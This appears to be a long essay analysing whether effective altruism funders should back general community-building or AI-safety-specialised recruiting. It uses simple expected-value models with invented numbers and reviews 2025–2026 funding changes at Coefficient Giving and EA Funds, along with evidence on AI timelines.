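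On average, the specialised programme yields 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. It wins if that is more than 7, which means that *p* must be below

(10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.375.

A funder who is 60% sure that AI will remain the top priority should therefore still choose the general programme.

Now suppose the funder can rebuild the general programme after discovering the mistake, at a cost of 3. The rebuilt programme yields 7, so the net payoff from specialising wrongly rises from 2 to 4, and the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Specialising is safer because the funder loses less if it is wrong. If rebuilding cost 5 or more, the funder would do no better than to accept the original 2, and the threshold would stay at 0.375.

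Short timelines also favour specialising, because the general programme's recruits may reach AI safety too late to do as much good. If the general programme therefore yields only 5 when AI stays on top, its average is 5 + 2*p*. The specialised programme's average, 10 − 8*p*, is higher than that if *p* is below 0.5, the same threshold as before. A wrong bet on AI still loses as much good as before, but the general programme now does less good if the bet is right.

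| Assumption | Specialised, AI stays on top | Specialised, another cause wins | General, AI stays on top | General, another cause wins | Specialise if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 10 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0.375 |
| Rebuilding costs 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Short timelines | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.625 |

Two funders who both put *p* at 0.45 could make opposite choices if one expects short timelines or cheap rebuilding and the other doesn't.

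Being able to rebuild helps only if someone notices that priorities have changed. A commenter on *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs EA per se* doubted that specialists would, because an organisation that works on one cause has a strong incentive, especially when raising funds, not to announce that the cause has become less important. If the funder notices only half the time, the average yield in the bad case is 3 instead of 4, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. One of 80,000 Hours' readers proposed that it state in advance what evidence would make it change back, which could have reduced this problem.

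The model also favours the general programme by assuming that its recruits follow the evidence to whichever cause comes out on top. If the programme's content leans towards AI and its funder rewards it for careers in AI, its recruits may be hardly more likely to switch causes than the specialist programme's. Suppose the general programme yields 5 instead of 7 when another cause wins. The threshold then rises from 0.375 to 0.5, because the general programme has a smaller advantage over the specialist one in that case.

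### How fast each route pays off

In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) accepts that keeping options open is often worthwhile but thinks people forget the downsides of delay. Each year of delay in building a field means one less year of work on the problem before it is too late. Some opportunities also disappear, such as the chance to influence a particular law. Delay can be better than acting now only if the decision maker will know more later or the action will become more valuable.

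A general programme adds a step before work on AI, because people spend time choosing a cause before they train for one, though some students go straight into the field. How much this delay matters depends on the participants. An experienced engineer might begin useful safety work within months of a specialised course, and if AI timelines are short, a year spent comparing causes would be a large part of the time available.

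For students, the difference is smaller, because the three years that MacAskill thinks they need apply to AI safety groups too. Timelines short enough to make general student groups a poor investment also hurt specialised ones. Suppose this delay reduces the specialised programme's yield from 10 to 9 and the general one's from 7 to 5. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44, rather than 0.5.

MacAskill also thinks there is a reasonable chance that nobody will build better-than-human AI within ten years. If so, he expects timelines to become much longer, because investment in AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate and each further year would bring less progress. He wants a movement that would still do well in that case. He plans to focus on AI himself for the next five years and then reassess.

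### How often have priorities changed?

No one in this debate has published estimates of *p*, the cost of rebuilding, or the relative yields of the two kinds of programme. The movement's history is a rough starting point.

Global health and poverty dominated the early EA surveys. *Have EA priorities changed over time* measured the net movement of people's preferences towards or away from each cause between the 2015 and 2017 surveys, and found scores of +29 for AI, +14 for other work on the far future and −8 for poverty. Rethink Priorities found that 42% of respondents to the 2019 survey had changed their main cause. Of these, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risks.

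The turn towards AI safety is the best past example of general capacity building helping effective altruists find a new priority. People who had joined to help the global poor were already in a community where others were arguing about AI, and many of them changed their work. But rationalist writers had developed much of the case for AI safety elsewhere, so the general programmes deserve more credit for spreading the idea than for discovering it.

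The case also shows only that members could move to AI, while the argument against specialising depends on their being able to leave it. People who move because the most respected members have moved may not change again until those members do.

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. If the movement has changed its top priority once in about 15 years, a crude estimate of the chance of another change is one in 15 each year, or about 29% over five years and 50% over ten. With the basic model's invented yields, a funder looking five years ahead would specialise, but one looking ten years ahead would not. A single event is very weak evidence for a rate. We should expect a young movement to change priorities more often than a mature one, though AI may change the world fast enough to upset old priorities.

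MacAskill expects it to, and he worries more about movements that fail to adapt. His examples are environmentalists who still oppose nuclear power and animal advocates who concentrate on veganism. He thinks both movements did much less good than they could have because their members became attached to particular answers, and he sees no reason to think effective altruism is immune. Robinson's claim that shared principles make a community adaptable is partly a claim that such a community can avoid this pattern.

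The share of people who changed causes is not an estimate of *p*, because people with different starting points may have heard the same arguments. *p* also differs from the chance that timelines turn out to be long, because AI could remain the top problem for decades. AI could also lose its place as more people work on AI safety, because each additional recruit may do less good there than in a smaller field.

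### Can people trained for AI move?

The specialised programme's yield of 2 in the bad case depends on how many of its recruits can work on something else. *Building an Effective Altruism Community* argued that people often learn best by working on a concrete problem, and that many of the skills they gain will be useful on the next one. A manager, fundraiser or policy adviser from AI safety could probably move to pandemic prevention fairly quickly, but a researcher who has spent five years studying the internal workings of neural networks would have much more to learn.

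If recruits can move easily enough to raise that yield from 2 to 5, the threshold becomes 0.6. Most of the new priorities MacAskill proposes, such as the welfare of digital minds, are still about AI. A recruiter who expects any new priority to be about AI has less reason to worry about specialising than one who expects something like insect welfare.

People also need to want to switch causes. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, written by an organiser, argued that AI safety groups taught many EA ideas anyway, since students still had to decide whether research, policy or communication would do the most to reduce existential risk. The organiser's early impression was that the most involved students were asking how to reduce the risk as much as possible, rather than which problem was most interesting. But the groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, which felt slightly unnatural to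 stress in that setting.

Some recruits may use their training to build more capable AI instead. One commenter there believed they knew people who had done this after going through AI safety programmes and not finding, or not wanting, safety jobs. Another knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job. If AI safety lost its priority, and with it much of its funding, more people might make the same move. If that did enough harm to change the 2 to −2, the threshold would drop to 0.25.

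*On focusing resources more on particular fields vs EA per se* argues that general programmes make it easier to switch fields because members meet people from other fields. It adds that many people in the general community are deliberately "up for grabs", so a field with a good case can recruit them from the others. If funders build separate fields instead, people and money will move less easily, so it matters more to get the initial division right. The memo nevertheless supports a modest shift towards separate fields, and says that a larger one could be right for people with good reason to be confident about which problems are most pressing.

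### One organisation or the whole movement

When the Stanford organiser argued for AI groups, a commenter warned against putting "all our eggs in one highly speculative basket". Someone else replied that general community building still existed and that the proposal was only to do somewhat more AI-focused work. If one organisation specialises, the movement can still keep most of its option value, provided that others continue general community building.

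Diminishing returns are a reason for organisations to divide the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.2 and two organisations each run one programme. The first specialised programme has an expected yield of 8.4, compared with 7 for a general one. A second specialised programme competes for the same mentors and jobs, so it yields only 6 if AI stays the top priority, and its expected yield is 5.2. Two specialised programmes therefore have a combined expected yield of 13.6, compared with 15.4 for one of each. An organisation that decides as if it were alone will specialise, but it should stay general if the other has already specialised.

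Robinson had this kind of portfolio in mind when he said the movement needed both approaches. Organisations and organisers also have different strengths. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, AI safety programmes attracted about five times as many applications as EA ones after similar amounts of outreach, and about two dozen of the participants had done very well in international competitions. An AI specialist would be foolish to ignore an opportunity like that, but a good ethics teacher who knows little about machine learning may still do more good by running the EA group.

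General programmes can also benefit donors who favour different causes. In an example from *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, Alice cares most about poverty and Bob about animals. Each thinks that a dollar for community building helps their cause 60% as much as a dollar given directly. If each gives a dollar directly, each cause gets a dollar's worth of help, but if both give to community building instead, each cause gets $1.20 worth, 60 cents from each donor. This benefit disappears if the community sends nearly everyone into AI, because neither poverty nor animals then gets the 60 cents per donor.

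The division of labour is fragile if every organisation depends on the same funder. Suppose each of two general organisations has a 20% chance of losing its funding. The chance that both lose it is 4% if they have separate funders who decide independently, but 20% if one funder makes a single decision about both. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both CEA and 80,000 Hours.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* discusses a related danger called the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone, the most eager member decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone eager enough to act. The usual remedy is for members to consult one another first. 80,000 Hours could not end general recruiting by itself, so the curse applies to it only weakly. Open Philanthropy came much closer to being able to,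 because few other donors could have replaced its grants.

The article also points out that a movement with a recurring chance to take an irreversible step will almost certainly take it eventually. If the chance is 5% each year, it will more likely than not have done so within 14 years. A general organisation that must persuade the same funder to renew its grant every year or two faces a similar risk, because a single refusal could close a programme that would take years to rebuild.

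More funders would reduce this risk by making the movement less dependent on Open Philanthropy. MacAskill expected the rising value of stakes in AI to give hundreds of people large sums to donate, totalling billions of dollars. But people who made their money from AI might be unusually likely to think it the most important cause. If so, a general organisation could have many possible donors but find that most preferred to fund AI safety.

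## November 2025 to December 2026: new funds and a much larger AI budget

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Most of its money had come from Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and already more than twice that in 2025. To attract more donors, it turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders could pay into.

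Two of these funds now covered the GCR capacity-building team's work. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covered AI, and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund covered work on several risks at once, including support for the EA community. Coefficient Giving said on the EA Forum that the team's staff, structure and tasks had not changed and that it would still fund CEA. The Opportunities Fund supports EA work "with a GCR focus", so it is not the separate programme for EA itself that five members of the 2023 working group had wanted.

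A donor can now pay for AI safety courses without also funding EA Global. Some donors may prefer this because of effective altruism's reputation. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the EA label had "a lot of baggage", though he added that his organization still funded much of EA's infrastructure.

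The effect of outside money for AI on general programmes depends on what Coefficient Giving does with Good Ventures' money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Good Ventures gives $90 million for AI field-building and $10 million for general programmes, and that outside donors then add $100 million for AI alone. If Good Ventures' money stays where it is, general programmes still get $10 million, but their share of the total falls from 10% to 5%. Coefficient Giving could instead keep their share at 10% by moving $10 million of Good Ventures' money from AI to general programmes, which would double their budget to $20 million.

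Coefficient Giving has not promised to rebalance in this way. It said it was comfortable with donors' choices moving the overall split somewhat away from what it considers best. General programmes will most likely get a smaller share of the total but no less money, as long as Good Ventures keeps paying for them.

### A billion dollars for AI

The AI budget grew faster in 2026 than Berger had expected. In March, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, because staff would spend much of their time helping to start new organisations. By May a Coefficient Giving hiring post put the year's grants for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk at around $1 billion. Emily Oehlsen, who leads this work, later expected over $1 billion for AI alone. She gave these figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling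 Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| Commitments, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 when she wrote |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

This budget has grown sixfold since 2024, but Oehlsen did not say how much of it went to field-building, so spending on recruiting may not have grown at the same rate. Her largest examples were research organisations. Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research. Redwood Research was to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. An institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety received $10 million. These four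 grants come to about $308 million, twice the combined value of the twelve large capacity-building awards from January 2022 to June 2025.

In its May hiring post, Coefficient Giving said its biggest bottleneck was people, not money. It was recruiting at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its catastrophic risk teams, where grantmakers were already responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year each. In a second post that month, it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably handle over $30 million in the first year.

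A commenter there found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million immediately. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who distribute millions after a month or two of work. The post's author replied that such groups might be trying to diversify their funders, have recently received a grant, be waiting for a review, or not spend the extra money well enough to meet the funding bar. He added that much of the new staff's time would go into identifying missing organisations and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

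The staff shortage comes partly from Coefficient Giving's choice about how to give. It had closed one of its open calls for AI proposals to free up time for creating new grantees, though it would have preferred to keep the call open as well.

The vacancies also complicate the case for specialised recruiting, because most of the jobs did not require deep technical expertise. Coefficient Giving wanted strong general judgement and the ability to learn complicated subjects quickly, which general EA programmes claim to develop. It would be useful to know how many of its hires came through those programmes and how many through AI safety courses.

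### Growth outside AI

Coefficient Giving reported that the Effective Giving and Careers fund, which supports this work from a global health and wellbeing perspective, also had nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in earlier years. Since 2022 the fund had made over 60 grants totaling more than $30 million, or roughly $8 million a year, so nearly tripling its budget would give it somewhat over $20 million. Some of the increase was a one-time carryover of unspent money from earlier years.

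It spent a large part of this on careers. Coefficient Giving later announced about $13 million for 28 organisations that help people move into high-impact work, far more than it had planned, because it received so many good applications. This was over two-fifths of what the fund gave across all its areas in its first four years. There was evidently room for more career advice outside AI after 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus.

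But the fund decided not to prioritize research comparing causes. It said that the benefits are hard to evaluate, that the work has to be very good to be useful, and that its staff had limited time, though it was willing to reconsider later. Its growth therefore helps people who have already chosen global health and those who are still deciding, but does little to produce the comparisons that specialists need to notice a mistake.

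Direct spending on other causes rose sharply too. Coefficient Giving increased its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. It joined GiveWell in a $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, its largest ever, and started a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adapt to cuts in foreign aid. It also offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI could improve health and wellbeing, especially for the global poor. MacAskill had similarly urged people in established causes to ask what AI would change for them.

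Coefficient Giving still funded several causes on a very large scale, so it had not specialised in AI in the way that 80,000 Hours had. Its AI specialisation was mostly in how its catastrophic risk teams recruited and trained people.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

In the summer of 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed after nine years. It had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each, and had often given individuals and new projects their first funding.

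Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in its closing announcement that few others had funded AI safety in 2017 but many now did. He and the other part-time managers also thought they had better uses for their time. Another reason was that some of the grants he had been keenest on, which went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for CEA, the general organisation that had absorbed EA Funds. He had begun to consider only grants that CEA could manage. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it. Zabel had predicted this kind of friction in 2022, when she argued for separating the brands.

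The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round started by Oliver Habryka. Dustin Moskovitz was one of its donors, two years after Good Ventures withdrew from Habryka's organisation. The other quarter, about $1 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund, a successor run by EA Funds.

The new fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with field-building and forecasting that help them. EA Funds expects a small minority of grants to go to related subjects, such as the possible sentience of digital minds. For now, the fund will not support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless it also concerns AI, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities and has little expertise in those areas.

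Parikh acknowledged that the old fund had mostly supported AI work in recent years, so the change in grants may be small. But the new fund does not accept proposals for preventing an ordinary nuclear war, which the old fund would have considered. Its managers will also see fewer proposals that might persuade them that another risk deserves more funding.

Small donors lost a second general option at about the same time. Giving What We Can had distributed its Risks and Resilience Fund through the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview was closing the latter as well. Giving What We Can reported in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it had approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. It planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund and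 others in early 2027, so some donations made after September 2026 would have to wait. Founders Pledge still offered a general fund for catastrophic risks, though Giving What We Can had not yet evaluated it.

### Organisations or recruits?

EA Funds justified the new fund by arguing that AI safety already has many fellowships, courses and research programmes for finding and training people, but much less support for starting organisations. This reasoning challenges much of the capacity building since 2022. Donors can't hire a thousand researchers directly, so they need organisations with managers, offices and plans. EA Funds thinks there are too few of these to use the money that is coming.

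More money will not automatically produce founders, but how many people try to start something depends partly on what they must give up. Someone with a safe job may not risk months of uncertain fundraising. EA Funds thinks a quick grant of $25,000 can determine whether that person runs a pilot, and larger funders seldom make grants so small. The new fund will typically make grants under $150,000. It expects most to achieve little and hopes a few big successes will justify the rest.

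The figures support the worry about whether the field can absorb the money. About 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety organisations in 2025, so Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026 is roughly $900,000 for each of them. Far more people are already training for the field than are likely to find posts in it soon. Training another hundred would not create any posts, but a founder could create ten by building an organisation.

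Berger cited MATS as an example of what a small early grant can do, recalling that it began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each of about 100 people, and reported that over 80% of its former participants worked full-time in AI safety and security. However, Berger chose MATS because it succeeded, and nobody has published how many similar grants failed.

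Training people and creating organisations overlap. MATS, which trains recruits, is itself an organisation, and one of its participants founded Apollo Research. A funder who cut training programmes to pay for founders might find fewer founders a few years later.

Others in the field describe the shortage differently. Oehlsen wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and she wanted many more people in both AI safety and biosecurity. But she also launched Project Tailwind to look for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations, particularly among staff at the leading AI companies. Parikh doubted that grantmakers' time was the main limit on spending billions of dollars well. He was more concerned about whether the community could notice and act on important ideas that others had underrated.

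If EA Funds is right, introductory AI safety courses lose some of their advantage over introductory EA courses, because both mostly produce junior people. Experienced managers and founders become more valuable, and a recruiter might do better to approach a hospital administrator or a start-up executive than another computer science student. If Parikh is right, the field needs people who question its priorities. General programmes seem more likely to train such people, though they have yet to show that they do.

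### How large is the wave of money?

Much of this planning assumes that people who became rich from AI will soon give away very large sums. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that they could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. The lower figure assumes that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI create $370 billion in charitable assets and that donors spend 10% of these each year. She expected donors to spend much of the early money on making the transition to advanced AI go well.

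Berger thought $40 billion a year was a fair reading of Ransohoff's model, but said he had "basically no idea" how it would turn out, because the donors are individuals who have yet to decide. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, about a tenth of what Ransohoff expects but still two or three times Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* adds that donors may not honour their pledges, or may leave the money in donor-advised funds, which can hold charitable money for years.

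An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) disputed that new organisations are needed to spend the money. The United States already has 1.8 million non-profits, which use about $600 billion in donations each year. Few of them work on AI safety, so this does not answer EA Funds. But it gives new donors a reason to consider other causes, where charities that can use large sums already exist. If the new money arrives, helping donors compare causes could be much more valuable than it was in 2022.

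### Were the short timelines right?

80,000 Hours had relied heavily on the prospect of AGI by about 2030, and Zabel had come to see short timelines as the strongest reason to recruit people directly to work on existential risk. Both judgments look sounder at the end of 2026 than they did at the time.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey,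 the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd was partly assessing his own work, and he did so before some of the forecasts' deadlines. The early timing biases the results, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too slow in April but cannot prove too fast until December. The gaps in mathematics are too large for this bias to explain. He also found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet, so AI's capabilities surprised them more than its economic effects did.

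A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which the company published. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

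This change of pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the line should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up, and a few more models would show whether it has. Loss also leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published his company's loss curve in reply, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

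Other measures, which don't depend on one company, also suggest that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Progress was still slower than in AI 2027, the scenario that 80,000 Hours had dramatised. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and a July update raised the estimate to about 75%.

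These results strengthen the argument against delay, since a year spent choosing a cause is a greater loss when fewer years remain. Fast progress also makes it more likely that governments and companies will settle the rules for AI soon, which was another of 80,000 Hours' reasons for acting quickly.

But even if the work is urgent, some recruits may have entered the field anyway, and an AI course may not add more people to it than a general course would. Another safety researcher may not reduce the risk by much. Today's version of AI safety may also not remain the best thing to work on, since faster change could make new problems the most important ones sooner.

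At Coefficient Giving, Zabel now leads a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of dates. Oehlsen now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to, but she thinks most of her teams' work is worth doing even if it is further off.

Short timelines can even be a reason against some specialised training. Many employees of the leading AI companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. If they are right, a student who starts three years of training for technical safety work in 2026 may finish after AI systems have taken over much of that work.
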